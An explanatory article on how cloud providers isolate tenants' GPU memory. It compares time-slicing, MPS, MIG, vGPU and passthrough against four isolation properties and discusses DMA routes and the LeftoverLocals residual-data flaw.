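# GPU memory isolation and the blocking of peer-to-peer transfers between tenants

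## GPUs, tenants and the routes to GPU memory

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that carries out thousands of calculations at the same time. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, but data centres now use them mainly to train and run AI models. A typical AI server contains eight GPUs, each with its own memory, separate from the server's main memory. Because these servers are expensive, many organisations rent them from cloud providers, and a provider may place several customers on one server, sometimes on one GPU. These customers, called tenants, usually do not know each other and have no reason to trust each other.

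The provider has to keep each tenant's data in GPU memory away from other tenants. It can divide one GPU into separate hardware instances, or assign whole GPUs to separate virtual machines. Neither step is enough if one device can still read another device's memory directly, so the provider also has to control transfers between devices.

### Why providers share GPUs

Most GPUs are idle much of the time. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) examines a cluster where half of the jobs that reserved a single GPU used less than 5% of its computing capacity on average, and only one in ten averaged more than 50%. *DeepShare* (2026) cites production studies with overall utilization between 25% and 52%. It also reports 19.8% from its own one-week measurement of a university cluster of 219 GPUs, even though jobs were waiting in queues behind fixed quotas. Memory is also underused. *Harvest* (2026)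 reports median memory utilization of 28.78% in a cluster where a major cloud provider runs trained models.

Sharing recovers some of this waste. Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aegaeon*, found that 17.7% of the GPUs in a fleet of about 30,000 at Alibaba served only 1.35% of requests. Letting several models take turns on the same GPUs cut the number used for one group of models from 1,192 to 213. Alibaba ran the serving software itself, so no customer's code was on the machines. A provider that rents GPUs to strangers has the same financial motive to share them but a harder security problem. According to *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), denser sharing spreads the cost of the hardware over more users but weakens the isolation between them.

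One example will serve throughout: a server with eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs, numbered 0 to 7, and five tenants.

| GPUs | Tenant | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | A | Trains a model on its own documents |
| 4–5 | B | Adapts an existing model to a new task |
| 6 | C | Serves a private model to paying users |
| 7 | D and E | Two small jobs that share the GPU |

The sizes are realistic. Google Cloud rents H100s in groups of one, two, four or eight, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google launches VMs with H100 GPUs in smaller machine types*. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Single GPU P5 instances are now generally available* (2025) announced a one-GPU size. Tenants A, B and C each have a virtual machine. D and E may have virtual machines or containers, and the choice matters a good deal for security.

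### What a tenant stands to lose

Tenant C's main asset is its model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM* that for many AI companies the trained model is the entire product. A competitor with a copy could serve it at almost no extra cost. The weights are also an unusually steady target, because C's software copies them into GPU memory once, when the service starts, and they normally stay there unencrypted for as long as it runs. Common AI software stores them in large unbroken blocks and reads them in a predictable order. According to Jain and colleagues, this regularity lets an attacker with only a raw copy of the memory work out where each layer begins and what its parameters are.

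Tenant A also has training data to protect. A GPU program needs its data in GPU memory, so A's documents pass through the memory of GPUs 0 to 3 in some numerical form, in batches.

Prompts and outputs are at risk wherever a language model answers users. While generating an answer, the model stores intermediate results derived from the user's text in the KV cache, for every token (a word or piece of a word). The risk exists even inside one company. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) describes a shared cluster whose GPU memory holds proprietary code, database schemas and request contexts from several departments.

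C's memory needs protection from writes as well as reads. An attacker who can write to it can alter the weights, and the model will then give wrong answers while the service appears to run normally.

### One memory read, step by step

When tenant C's program on GPU 6 needs a weight, the request starts in a compute unit, which NVIDIA calls a streaming multiprocessor. An H100 has 132 of them, and each runs threads in groups of 32 that execute the same instruction together.

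The compute unit first checks its own small cache, called L1. In *Uncovering the Memory Hierarchy of Modern NVIDIA GPUs for Accurate Simulation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) timed a successful L1 read at 31 clock cycles on the H20, a close relative of the H100. If the weight is not in L1, the request has to go further, and the GPU needs the weight's physical address in memory.

C's program does not have this information. It uses virtual addresses, which have meaning only within one GPU context, the GPU's counterpart to a running process on an ordinary computer. Two programs can therefore use the same virtual address for different data. Each context has its own page table, which the GPU's memory management unit (MMU) uses to convert virtual addresses to physical ones.

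Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, worked out the format of these tables for the two NVIDIA generations before the H100, partly by searching through copies of GPU memory. A virtual address there has 49 bits. For a page of 2 MB, the usual size, the MMU proceeds as follows:

1. The top 2 bits select an entry in the highest table, which gives the location of a table one level down.
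2. The next 9 bits select an entry in that table, and the 9 after those an entry in the table below it.
3. The next 8 bits select an entry in the last table, which gives the physical page.
4. The remaining 21 bits give the position within the page, since 2<sup>21</sup> bytes make 2 MB.

Smaller pages, of 64 KB or 4 KB, need one more table. The final entry also holds permissions. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists a read-only bit, a privilege bit and a two-bit field that determines whether the page is in GPU memory or the host's main memory. The tables are in GPU memory, alongside ordinary programs' data.

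Reading several tables for every access would be very slow. *Dead on Arrival* (Anik, Jung and colleagues, 2026) simulates a GPU on which each level of table takes 254 cycles to read, so reading all four takes about 1,000. The MMU avoids most of this work with translation lookaside buffers (TLBs), small caches of recent translations. *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks* (Jin, Guo and Zhang, 2026) reports three levels of TLB on NVIDIA's A10, a GPU that clouds often divide among tenants. Each pair of compute units has a TLB with 16 entries for data, each cluster of twelve compute units has a larger one, and the whole GPU shares the last. With 2 MB pages, that last TLB can cover 64 GB of addresses.

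Once the physical address is known, the request crosses an on-chip network, the crossbar, to the L2 cache. *Behind Bars*, by Gu, Levine and colleagues, gives the cache's size on the H100 as 50 MB. The L2 is divided into many slices, and a hash of the address determines which slice handles a given piece of data. If that slice has no copy, the request goes to a memory controller and then to DRAM, the GPU's main memory. The H100 described in the paper has 80 GB of DRAM.

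DRAM stores data in rows of cells, which are grouped into banks. The H100 uses a type of DRAM called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), while many workstation GPUs use another type, GDDR6. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the memory controller reads data from GDDR6. The controller opens a row, which copies the whole row into a buffer, and reads the requested part from there. It must close that row before it can open another in the same bank. After the read, the weight travels back to the compute unit.

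Translation is the most important step in this sequence for isolation, because the GPU applies the permissions there and the later stages work with physical addresses. In the *GPUBreach* experiments by Lin and colleagues, a program that gained control of its own page-table entries on an undivided workstation GPU could read and write any part of the GPU's memory.

### The host: PCIe, DMA and the driver

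The rest of the server, including its central processor (CPU) and main memory, is the host. PCI Express (PCIe) links connect the host to the GPUs, network cards and storage drives in a tree. The devices are the leaves, switches may join several branches, and the root complex at the top connects the tree to the CPU and main memory.

A GPU program begins on the host, where its CPU code reserves GPU memory, copies the input there, launches functions on the GPU (called kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system) and copies the results back. For large copies, an engine on the GPU moves the data instead of the CPU. It sends read or write requests over PCIe to the root complex, where a unit called the IOMMU can translate and check their addresses, and the data then flow directly between host memory and the GPU. This is direct memory access (DMA), which network cards and drives also use. A device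 can also address such a request to another device, which is called a peer-to-peer (P2P) transfer. For transfers among themselves, NVIDIA's GPUs also have NVLink, a set of connections separate from PCIe.

The driver is the software that manages a GPU. Its most powerful part runs inside the operating system's kernel, the core program with full control of the machine. This part of the driver allocates GPU memory, fills in the page tables and passes commands to the GPU. A small processor on the GPU runs NVIDIA's firmware and handles some of this management. Ordinary GPU programs must request memory from the driver and work within the address space it sets up for them.

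Tenants share more of this software when they use containers than when they use virtual machines. A container packages a tenant's programs and restricts what they can see of the system, but all containers on a host use the same kernel and GPU driver. A virtual machine imitates a complete computer and has its own operating system, called the guest, which usually contains its own GPU driver. A program called the hypervisor runs the virtual machines and divides the hardware among them.

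Red Hat, which sells software for both arrangements, points out that when tenants share a host kernel, updating the driver for one updates it for all. A flaw in that driver also exposes all of them. With virtual machines, the only software tenants share is the hypervisor, the provider's management software and the firmware. Providers cannot always choose between the two arrangements, though. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) notes that NVIDIA's software for sharing a GPU among virtual machines does not run on the company's Grace Hopper, which combines an Arm processor with a GPU, so tenants who share the GPU there use containers and a common driver.

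### Three routes to another tenant's data

Wang and Oswald (2024), in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, observe that CPUs generally enforce stricter separation of privileges and memory than GPUs, which historically lacked such safeguards. CPUs have had these protections for decades, and GPUs gained them later. On the example server, an attacker could try to reach another tenant's data in three ways.

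**Compute units on the same GPU.** Tenant D runs a program on GPU 7 and tries to read an address that leads to tenant E's data. The two tenants' requests may pass through the same last-level TLB, L2 cache and memory controllers. Even if D cannot read E's memory, D may notice when E's activity slows D's requests.

**DMA from another device.** Tenant B has no program on GPU 6, but its own GPUs 4 and 5 can send requests over PCIe and NVLink. If one of those requests reaches GPU 6, B may obtain C's weights. The page table of C's program doesn't protect them, because it translates requests from C's own compute units, and B's request comes from outside the GPU. B's GPUs could also send requests to host memory that belongs to C's virtual machine. Jain and colleagues treat a GPU on the same interconnect as a separate attacker position, for much the same reason.

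The driver, hypervisor and firmware that manage the GPU control which memory each tenant receives. An attacker who finds a flaw in one of them may be able to make it map another tenant's page, or may receive memory that still contains the previous tenant's data.

The routes can also combine. A GPU page-table entry may point to host memory, so one wrong entry is enough to turn an ordinary read by a compute unit into a DMA read of host memory.

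### The attacker and the provider

The attacker is a paying tenant. They can run any code in their own allocation, including hand-written machine instructions that NVIDIA's compiler would never produce, and they can time their own memory accesses to within a few clock cycles. They don't need a stolen password or special rights on the host, but they must share a server, or for some attacks a single GPU, with the victim. This is a reasonable assumption because researchers have repeatedly shown ways to get a rented virtual machine placed on the same server as a chosen target.

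An attacker in a virtual machine has more power than one in a container because they also control the guest's operating system and GPU driver. They can rewrite the driver to send commands to the GPU that NVIDIA's version would refuse to send, so a check that exists only in the guest's driver doesn't protect other tenants. An attacker in a container can't rewrite the driver, because it belongs to the host. However, other tenants use the same driver, and the attacker can try to exploit it through any request it accepts.

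In this threat model, the provider is honest. It does not spy on its tenants, tries to configure the server correctly, and keeps attackers out of the building. It can still make mistakes, and its software can have flaws for a tenant to find. Some researchers assume less trust. Jain and colleagues, for example, include an attacker who attaches a probe to the PCIe connection. The main exception to the assumption of an honest provider is confidential computing, which uses hardware protection and encryption to shield a tenant from the provider as well.

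## What it means for memory to be isolated

Providers and hardware makers use "isolation" to mean four different properties of a shared GPU. A sharing method can have some of these properties without the others, so promising that two tenants are isolated means little without specifying which properties apply.

### Four properties

Access isolation means that no instruction or transfer by one tenant can read or write memory assigned to another. A single successful read violates it, even if the attacker gets only a few bytes and the victim never notices. On the example server, tenant D would violate it by loading one of E's weights on GPU 7, and tenant B would by copying C's weights from GPU 6 over PCIe.

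When E's program ends or pauses, the GPU may give D some of the memory that E was using. Whatever E left there is residual data, which must be cleared before D can read it. If D finds even part of one of E's prompts, the clearing has failed. Access isolation still holds in that case, because the memory now belongs to D and D is allowed to read it.

Freedom from interference means that one tenant's activity does not measurably change the speed or behaviour of another's work. The GPU fails this strict standard if E's answers take 5% longer whenever D is busy. The slowdown does not directly reveal E's data, but an attacker who can measure it may be able to infer what E is doing.

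Fault isolation means that one tenant's crash does not stop another's work. If tenant D runs an illegal instruction and tenant E's service goes down as a result, the GPU lacks fault isolation.

None of these properties guarantees another. If a provider rents out a whole GPU without clearing the previous customer's data from memory, the new tenant can read that data, even though no other tenant is on the GPU to slow or crash its work. A GPU that erases every page before reassigning it might still let an attacker with a corrupted page table, as in the *GPUBreach* experiments, read data that another program is using. The attacker can do this without crashing or slowing that program.

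### Time-slicing

The simplest way for D and E to share GPU 7 is to take turns. *Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience in NVIDIA MPS* (Liu, Cui et al., 2026) describes the mechanism. Each program has its own GPU context and sends commands through queues called channels. The GPU puts each context's channels into a time-slice group, and a hardware scheduler gives each group a turn, so kernels from D and E never run at the same time.

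E's data normally stays in the GPU's DRAM during D's turn, so its protection comes from the page tables rather than from taking turns. Barring a driver error or tampering, no entry in D's page tables leads to E's private pages.

This seems to conflict with a common claim about time-slicing. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes*, a guide for users of the Kubernetes container-management system, warns of "no memory or fault-isolation between replicas", where a replica is one share of the GPU. AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* also says that time-slicing provides no memory isolation. Taken literally, these statements would mean that D can read E's memory.

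Other documents, including some of NVIDIA's, contradict that reading. NVIDIA's guide to Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which divides a GPU into hardware instances, lists a distinct address space and fault isolation among the properties of every GPU context (NVIDIA, 2025). Google Cloud's *About GPU sharing strategies in GKE* states that time-slicing isolates address spaces, performance and errors.

"Memory isolation" often refers to the amount of memory each program can use. Kubernetes' *Time-slicing* also uses the phrase "no memory isolation", but explains that a container which allocates more than expected can affect the others. Google Cloud also notes that time-slicing enforces no memory limit between jobs. On GPU 7, D could reserve 75 of the 80 GB, and E's next request for memory might then fail, which might stop E's program. This would be a serious form of interference, even though D never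 read any of E's data.

So the common claim holds for capacity but not for access. Microsoft says more accurately that time-slicing lacks "hardware-level isolation". Only page tables separate D from E, and in containers both tenants depend on the same driver to fill in those tables correctly. This arrangement does separate the tenants' memory, but a provider with hostile tenants has good reason to be wary of it.

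Time-slicing can also include a memory limit. NVIDIA's vGPU software, which presents part of a GPU to a virtual machine as a virtual device, can give each virtual machine a fixed amount of memory while the machines take turns using the GPU. NVIDIA (2020) describes a 40 GB A100 divided this way among ten virtual machines, each with 4 GB, and lists address-space isolation as a feature.

NVIDIA's warning about faults is also too broad. Liu and colleagues found that after a fatal error, the driver and firmware shut down every channel in the affected time-slice group and leave other groups intact. Under time-slicing, D and E are in different groups, so D's illegal instruction ends only D's work. However, overheating or an uncorrectable hardware error can force a reset of the whole GPU, which stops everyone's work.

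Google Cloud overstates performance isolation. According to NVIDIA, the GPU gives every process equal time, and a tenant can start any number of processes. If tenant D runs nine busy processes and tenant E runs one, D gets about 90% of the GPU's time.

### Multi-Process Service

Small programs often leave most of a GPU's compute units idle during their turn. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several programs, called clients, run at once. An MPS server combines their channels in one shared context and one time-slice group, so the GPU can start kernels from different clients in the same turn.

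The clients share a context but have "fully isolated GPU address spaces", according to NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS*. An older edition of the document explains that on GPUs made before the Volta generation of 2017, clients received different parts of one address space. Access isolation could fail on those GPUs because a program that wrote past the end of its own data could change another program's memory without triggering an error.

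On a current GPU the same mistake has almost the opposite result. Suppose D and E share GPU 7 through MPS, and D writes to an address that its page table does not cover:

1. The memory management unit cannot translate the address, so it blocks the write and records a fault, along with the channel that caused it.
2. The driver finds no way to resolve the fault and reports it to the GPU's management firmware as fatal.
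3. The firmware shuts down every channel in the time-slice group.
4. That group also contains E's channels, so E's program ends too.

E's data was never exposed. The page tables stopped the write, and the response to the blocked write then stopped E.

Liu and colleagues tested how far such faults spread by triggering them in one client while a second client ran kernels in a loop. Of the nine kinds of fatal memory fault a user's program could produce, seven killed the second client. The other two came from the copy engine, which moves data, and stayed contained because each client has its own time-slice group for copies. All five kinds of compute-unit error the researchers identified, such as an illegal instruction or a misaligned address, brought down every client. For these errors, the hardware does not report which channel was responsible.

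A hostile tenant can cause a memory fault with a line or two of code, and ordinary bugs often cause them too. Liu and colleagues cite a study of more than 2.1 million hours of H100 use in which memory faults that began in software made up 94% of reported critical errors. A fault can also affect clients on other GPUs. In an example from NVIDIA, a client causes a fault on one GPU while a second client is using both that GPU and another. Every client on either GPU then receives the error and has to exit.

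Software can contain some of these errors. Liu and colleagues changed NVIDIA's open-source driver module to redirect a faulty memory access to a dummy page, suspend the client responsible and then shut it down. A language model running alongside the faulty client showed no visible drop in throughput. This method does not work for compute-unit errors, so they relied instead on a standby copy of the program, which took over after 355 milliseconds. NVIDIA has since added a partial remedy. According to its *Common Tasks*, from driver release r610 an administrator can give clients exclusive sets of compute units, and an error that begins in one set no longer affects clients in the others. However, clients with exclusive sets cannot use each other's idle units.

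Without those exclusive sets, MPS clients compete for memory bandwidth and cache space. An administrator can limit how much of the GPU's compute capacity a client uses, but the limit does not reserve any capacity for other clients, and kernels from two clients may run on the same compute unit. MPS does let the administrator cap each client's memory, which ordinary time-slicing between containers does not.

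NVIDIA does not present MPS as a way to isolate unrelated users from each other. By default, only one user at a time can have an active MPS server. Another mode admits several users, but NVIDIA advises administrators to confirm first that isolation between those users "can be safely disregarded", which is not the case for D and E.

### Residual data: the LeftoverLocals case

Page tables control who can access a piece of memory, but they don't erase the data already in it. The security company Trail of Bits disclosed a clear example of this problem, the LeftoverLocals vulnerability, in January 2024.

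Local memory, which NVIDIA calls shared memory, is a small, fast store inside each compute unit. Programs use it for data that a group of threads needs repeatedly. Some GPUs did not clear it between one program's kernel and another's. An attacker could launch a kernel that reserved local memory and copied out the data left there without writing to it first. The attack worked between processes and between containers.

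Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) shows how much this could reveal about a chatbot's answers. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, the attacker recovered about 5.5 MB each time the victim's program used the GPU. For a model with seven billion parameters, this added up to about 181 MB per query, enough to reconstruct the model's response with high accuracy. The attacker found the numbers that enter the model's last layer in local memory, rather than the text itself. Because the model was public, the attacker also had its weights and could run the last layer to get the words.

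The researchers found the flaw on GPUs from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm, and learned that some from Imagination Technologies also had it. SecurityWeek reported that products from Arm, Intel and NVIDIA did not appear to be affected, so D could not have used this attack on the example server's H100s. That finding covers only local memory. Weights and the KV cache are in DRAM, which must be cleared separately before a page or a whole GPU passes to a new tenant.

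At the time of disclosure, Apple and Qualcomm had begun to release patches. Apple had fixed the flaw in its newest chips, the A17 and M3, but when Trail of Bits tested again that January, a MacBook Air with the older M2 was still vulnerable. AMD planned mitigations for March 2024 but did not intend to enable them by default, leaving that decision to the machine's operator. Tenants of a cloud with AMD GPUs therefore cannot assume they are protected until the provider confirms that the mitigations are enabled.

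SecurityWeek attributes the flaw to GPUs that "fail to properly isolate process memory". That description is fair in everyday language, but it doesn't show what needed fixing. The attacker read only local memory that the GPU had assigned to the attacker's own kernel, so stricter page tables would not have helped. The GPU or its driver had to erase local memory each time that memory passed from one program to the next, which can happen many times a second when programs take turns. A provider that wiped its GPUs thoroughly between customers, but not between turns, would still have been exposed.

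### The sharing methods compared

The table uses the four properties to compare time-slicing and MPS with two methods that have stronger boundaries, MIG and passthrough. Passthrough assigns a whole GPU to one virtual machine. The MIG and passthrough rows show what each design is meant to provide when the provider has configured it correctly.

| Method | Access isolation | Clearing of residual data | Freedom from interference | Fault isolation |
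|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | Yes, through separate page tables | Depends on the GPU and driver | No | Yes, unless the whole GPU needs a reset |
| MPS, Volta or newer | Yes, through separate page tables | Depends on the GPU and driver | No | No by default; partial with exclusive compute units |
| MIG | Yes, with separate memory hardware for each instance | Depends on clearing before an instance is reused | Mostly: separate compute units, cache and memory bandwidth | Yes, unless the whole GPU needs a reset |
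| Passthrough | Yes, if the provider also blocks transfers from other tenants' devices | Depends on a reset between virtual machines | Yes inside the GPU; not on links shared with other devices | Yes for faults inside the GPU |

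## Multi-Instance GPU: dividing one GPU among tenants

Under time-slicing and MPS, tenants D and E have separate page tables, but their data passes through the same L2 cache and memory controllers. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides that hardware between them as well. NVIDIA introduced it with the A100 in 2020, and later data-centre GPUs such as the H100 and B200 also have it. NVIDIA lists a maximum of seven instances for most of these GPUs and four for a few, such as the A30. A program sees an instance as a complete but smaller GPU.

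### What each instance receives

Suppose the provider divides GPU 7 into two instances, one for D and one for E. When D's program reads a weight from memory, the request follows the same path as on an undivided GPU, but most of the parts along it now serve only D:

1. The read starts in a compute unit that belongs to D's instance. E's programs cannot run there.
2. The memory management unit translates the address. The first two levels of TLB serve particular groups of compute units, so D and E have separate ones, according to *Improving Multi-Instance GPU Efficiency via Sub-Entry Sharing TLB Design* (2024).
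3. The request enters the crossbar through ports that only D's instance uses.
4. It reaches an L2 cache bank that holds data only for D's instance.
5. If the bank has no copy, one of D's own memory controllers fetches the data from DRAM, over address buses that no other instance uses.

The last three steps follow NVIDIA's *Introduction* to MIG. On an undivided GPU, a busy program can push another program's data out of the shared L2 cache. Under MIG, D can fill its own cache and saturate its own DRAM without reducing E's share of either.

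Two things prevent an ordinary load by D from reaching E's memory. First, D's page tables cover only memory from D's instance, and accessing any other address causes a fault that affects only that instance. Second, D's requests travel through D's crossbar ports to D's cache banks and controllers, which serve only D's part of the DRAM. Time-slicing provides only the first protection.

NVIDIA describes which hardware belongs to each instance, but not what happens when a page-table entry contains a physical address in another instance. It is therefore hard to judge how much the separate memory hardware would help if an attacker could rewrite page tables, and a provider should not rely on MIG alone to stop such an attacker. The separate hardware also does not protect host memory from page-table entries that point to it, because those requests leave the GPU over PCIe.

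### Slices and profiles

A provider cannot divide a GPU at any point it likes. NVIDIA's *Concepts* defines two building blocks. A memory slice is about one eighth of the GPU's memory, with the matching share of L2 cache and bandwidth. A compute slice is about one seventh of the compute units available in MIG mode. On the 40 GB version of the A100, the arithmetic is as follows:

- A memory slice has 40 ÷ 8 = 5 GB of DRAM and 40 ÷ 8 = 5 MB of L2 cache. Its share of the 1,555 GB/s of memory bandwidth is about 194 GB/s.
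- A compute slice has 98 ÷ 7 = 14 compute units.

The A100 has 108 compute units, so ten are unavailable in MIG mode. The chip's layout probably explains this. NVIDIA (2020) describes the A100 as having seven clusters with 14 or 16 compute units each. For the total to be 108, five clusters must have 16 and two 14. Using 14 from each cluster makes all the slices equal.

NVIDIA offers fixed combinations of slices, called profiles. The number before the "g" in a profile's name is the number of compute slices, and the number after it is the memory in gigabytes. These are the main profiles for the 40 GB A100:

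| Profile | Compute slices | Compute units | Memory slices | Maximum per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1g.5gb | 1 | 14 | 1 | 7 |
| 2g.10gb | 2 | 28 | 2 | 3 |
| 3g.20gb | 3 | 42 | 4 | 2 |
| 4g.20gb | 4 | 56 | 4 | 1 |
| 7g.40gb | 7 | 98 | 8 | 1 |

Seven 1g.5gb instances use all seven compute slices but only 35 GB of memory, which leaves one memory slice idle. Two 3g.20gb instances use all eight memory slices (four each) but only six compute slices (three each). The seventh compute slice cannot become its own instance because no memory is left for it, so its 14 compute units are idle.

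A 4g.20gb instance and a 3g.20gb instance together use every slice, but the two tenants have unequal shares. According to the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *Multi-Instance GPU*, these are the only two profiles on Narval, a Canadian research cluster, and a fifth of its A100 nodes offered instances in August 2024.

An instance's position in memory also affects which other instances a provider can create. NVIDIA allows a 3g.20gb instance to start at memory slice 0 or 4, but a 4g.20gb instance only at 0. If a provider puts the smaller instance at 0, it cannot then create the larger one, even though four compute slices and 20 GB are free.

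Splitting a GPU into two equal instances leaves a smaller share of its compute units idle on newer models. Panchal's *GPU Virtualization with MIG* lists 60 compute units for an H100's 3g.40gb profile and 132 for the whole GPU. If D and E each receive one of these instances on GPU 7, they leave 12 units idle, or 9%, compared with 14% of the units available in MIG mode on the A100. *Characterizing CUDA Locality Domains on Blackwell GPUs* (2026) cites a profile for NVIDIA's Blackwell generation with two instances of 70 units each, which leaves eight idle on a GPU where the researchers' measurements indicate 148.

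Fixed sizes can waste much more than this when a job does not fit. In tests with video-generation models on an 80 GB H100, Panchal could not run two copies of a large model under MIG, because each needed up to 58 GB and half of the GPU has only 40 GB. A smaller model fitted, and two instances each produced a video in 6 minutes 50 seconds, while the whole GPU took about 4 minutes to produce one. Three copies of the smaller model under MPS ran the GPU out of memory, and one failed. MIG prevents one instance from causing such a failure in another, because no instance can take another's memory. The same partitioning also prevents an instance from using another's idle compute units.

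### Two tenants in one GPU instance

So far, "instance" has meant a GPU instance, which has its own memory slices. An administrator can divide a GPU instance into compute instances. Each compute instance has its own compute units but shares the GPU instance's memory, cache and copy engines with the others. By default, a GPU instance contains one compute instance that uses all of its compute units, and programs treat the pair as one device.

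This matters if the provider creates one 3g.40gb instance on GPU 7 and puts both tenants in it, D with one compute slice and E with two. NVIDIA's tools would name their devices 1c.3g.40gb and 2c.3g.40gb, where the number before "c" is the number of compute slices. Both tenants would be using MIG without its memory separation, because their requests would go through the same crossbar ports, L2 banks and memory controllers to the same 40 GB of DRAM.

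As under time-slicing, separate page tables would stop D from loading E's weights, but they would be the only barrier. D could also use up memory that E needs and cause out-of-memory errors, which Panchal lists among the likely failures when several compute instances share a GPU instance.

The software also treats the two kinds of boundary differently. CUDA's inter-process communication (IPC) feature lets one program give another direct access to a block of its GPU memory. According to NVIDIA's *Deployment Considerations*, IPC works between compute instances but not between GPU instances. D cannot use IPC to take E's memory, because E's program would have to offer it first. But IPC support does mean that the driver can map one program's memory into another's address space within a GPU instance, which tenants who distrust each other do not need.

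A provider that wants MIG's memory separation must therefore give each tenant a separate GPU instance, even if it runs MPS inside an instance, which NVIDIA also supports. Tenants can partly check this from the device name, where a "c" means the administrator has subdivided the GPU instance.

### Who can create and use an instance

Creating an instance takes three steps. An administrator turns on MIG mode for the GPU, creates a GPU instance from a profile, and then creates a compute instance inside it. CUDA programs cannot run until all three are complete. The first step requires CAP_SYS_ADMIN, a Linux privilege that gives broad control of the machine. The other two require administrator (root) rights by default, but an administrator can delegate them through the mig-config permission.

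With containers, the provider must also make sure that D can use only D's instance. NVIDIA's driver has a separate access permission for every GPU instance and every compute instance, and a small device file represents each permission. The process works like this:

1. The provider starts D's container and specifies D's instance by its unique identifier.
2. NVIDIA's container software makes the device files for that instance available inside the container.
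3. A cgroup, a Linux feature that limits what a group of processes can use, blocks the container from opening the device files for other instances.
4. When D's program starts, it needs permission for both its compute instance and the GPU instance around it. An attempt to use E's instance fails because D's container has neither permission for it.

In NVIDIA's example, a management tool running inside a container lists only the one instance that the container received. A tenant can also set the environment variable CUDA_VISIBLE_DEVICES to choose which device a program uses. This variable is only a convenience because the tenant can change it at any time, so the cgroup is what enforces the limit.

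To preserve these controls, the provider must not run a tenant's container with CAP_SYS_ADMIN, which automatically gives a process every NVIDIA permission. The provider should also not give tenants mig-config, because it covers every MIG-capable GPU on the server. NVIDIA notes that a container with mig-config also needs access to all the instances that could exist on those GPUs.

A reboot destroys MIG instances, and on the H100 and later GPUs, unloading the driver also turns off MIG mode. The provider has to restore both before letting tenants back in.

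### vGPU and virtual functions

Virtual machines share a GPU through NVIDIA's vGPU software. Its host component, the Virtual GPU Manager, runs on the hypervisor. NVIDIA's *Overview* of the current version describes three ways to divide the GPU.

Virtual machines with time-sliced vGPUs take turns on the compute units, but each keeps a fixed share of memory until the provider destroys its vGPU. Virtual machines with MIG-backed vGPUs each have their own GPU instance and run at the same time. A third option puts several time-sliced virtual machines inside one GPU instance, and NVIDIA offers it only on two Blackwell server cards, the RTX PRO 6000 and RTX PRO 4500.

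NVIDIA describes both time-sliced and MIG-backed vGPUs as having "strong hardware memory and fault isolation". The GPU's hardware checks page tables in both cases, but only MIG-backed virtual machines have separate cache banks and memory controllers. An earlier NVIDIA brief distinguishes the two more clearly, calling time-slicing a software partition and MIG a hardware partition. Time-slicing does have an economic advantage, because a virtual machine can use turns that its neighbours don't need.

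The third arrangement also puts two tenants in one GPU instance. NVIDIA recommends it for "hard boundaries between tenant groups", and the boundaries do lie between groups. Two virtual machines in the same group share an instance's memory hardware and take turns on its compute units. A provider could reasonably group one company's departments together, but it should not group D with E.

Dividing the GPU does not by itself give a virtual machine a device to use. Current systems do this with single-root I/O virtualization (SR-IOV), a PCIe standard that lets one physical device appear as several. The device presents a number of virtual functions, each of which looks to the host like a separate PCIe device. AMD (2026) contrasts this with full software emulation, in which the hypervisor would have to imitate the GPU. Setting up D's share of GPU 7 as a MIG-backed vGPU involves these steps:

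1. The provider's administrator creates a GPU instance on the host. NVIDIA's *Host MIG Provisioning* requires root rights on the hypervisor for this.
2. The administrator creates a vGPU of the matching type. For example, type H100-2-20C corresponds to an instance with two compute slices and 20 GB.
3. The hypervisor assigns the virtual function for that vGPU to D's virtual machine.
4. D's guest driver finds what appears to be an ordinary GPU and sends work to it directly.
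5. When the GPU reads or writes host memory for D, its DMA requests carry the identity of D's virtual function. The IOMMU uses that identity to confine them to memory that belongs to D's virtual machine.

The last step depends on correct host settings. SUSE's *NVIDIA Virtual GPU for KVM Guests* tells administrators to enable both the IOMMU and SR-IOV for A100-generation GPUs. Red Hat's *Managing GPU devices in virtual machines* also calls for SR-IOV for vGPUs on modern NVIDIA hardware. Time-sliced vGPUs can use virtual functions too. SR-IOV gives each virtual machine a separate identity on PCIe, while MIG or the Virtual GPU Manager divides the memory inside the GPU.

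The host sets the boundary of D's GPU instance, even if D rewrites its guest driver. NVIDIA lets a guest rearrange the compute instances inside its own GPU instance, but this affects only D's own programs, and the extra compute instances disappear when the virtual machine shuts down.

A tenant with a whole GPU can also use MIG. Tenant B, for instance, could divide GPU 4 among its own staff from inside its virtual machine. B would then administer those instances, and the provider would not be involved in separating their users.

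### What MIG leaves shared

Even with separate GPU instances, D and E still depend on some of the same hardware and software:

| Part | D and E in separate GPU instances | D and E in one GPU instance, with separate compute instances |
|---|---|---|
| Compute units | Separate | Separate |
| L2 cache, memory controllers and DRAM | Separate | Shared |
| Copy engines | Separate | Shared |
| Last-level TLB | Shared on the A100's generation | Shared |
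| PCIe link | Shared | Shared |
| Power and cooling | Shared | Shared |
| GPU management firmware | Shared | Shared |
| Host GPU driver | Shared if they use containers | Shared if they use containers |

The PCIe link is the easiest of these for a tenant to saturate. An A100's link carries 31.5 GB/s in each direction, about one fiftieth of the GPU's memory bandwidth. If seven tenants each have a 1g.5gb instance and all copy data from the host at once, an equal share is 4.5 GB/s. *An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs* (2025) warns that one job with heavy PCIe traffic can slow the others. NVIDIA's promise to cloud providers that MIG "ensures one client cannot impact the work or scheduling of other clients" is therefore reasonable for compute units and memory bandwidth, but not for copies to and from the host.

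The last-level TLB is a less obvious exception. The scheduler study and *Improving Multi-Instance GPU Efficiency via Sub-Entry Sharing TLB Design* both report that all instances share it on GPUs of the A100's generation. D can therefore evict E's recent translations, which forces the GPU to read E's page tables again. This slows E but does not let D read E's memory.

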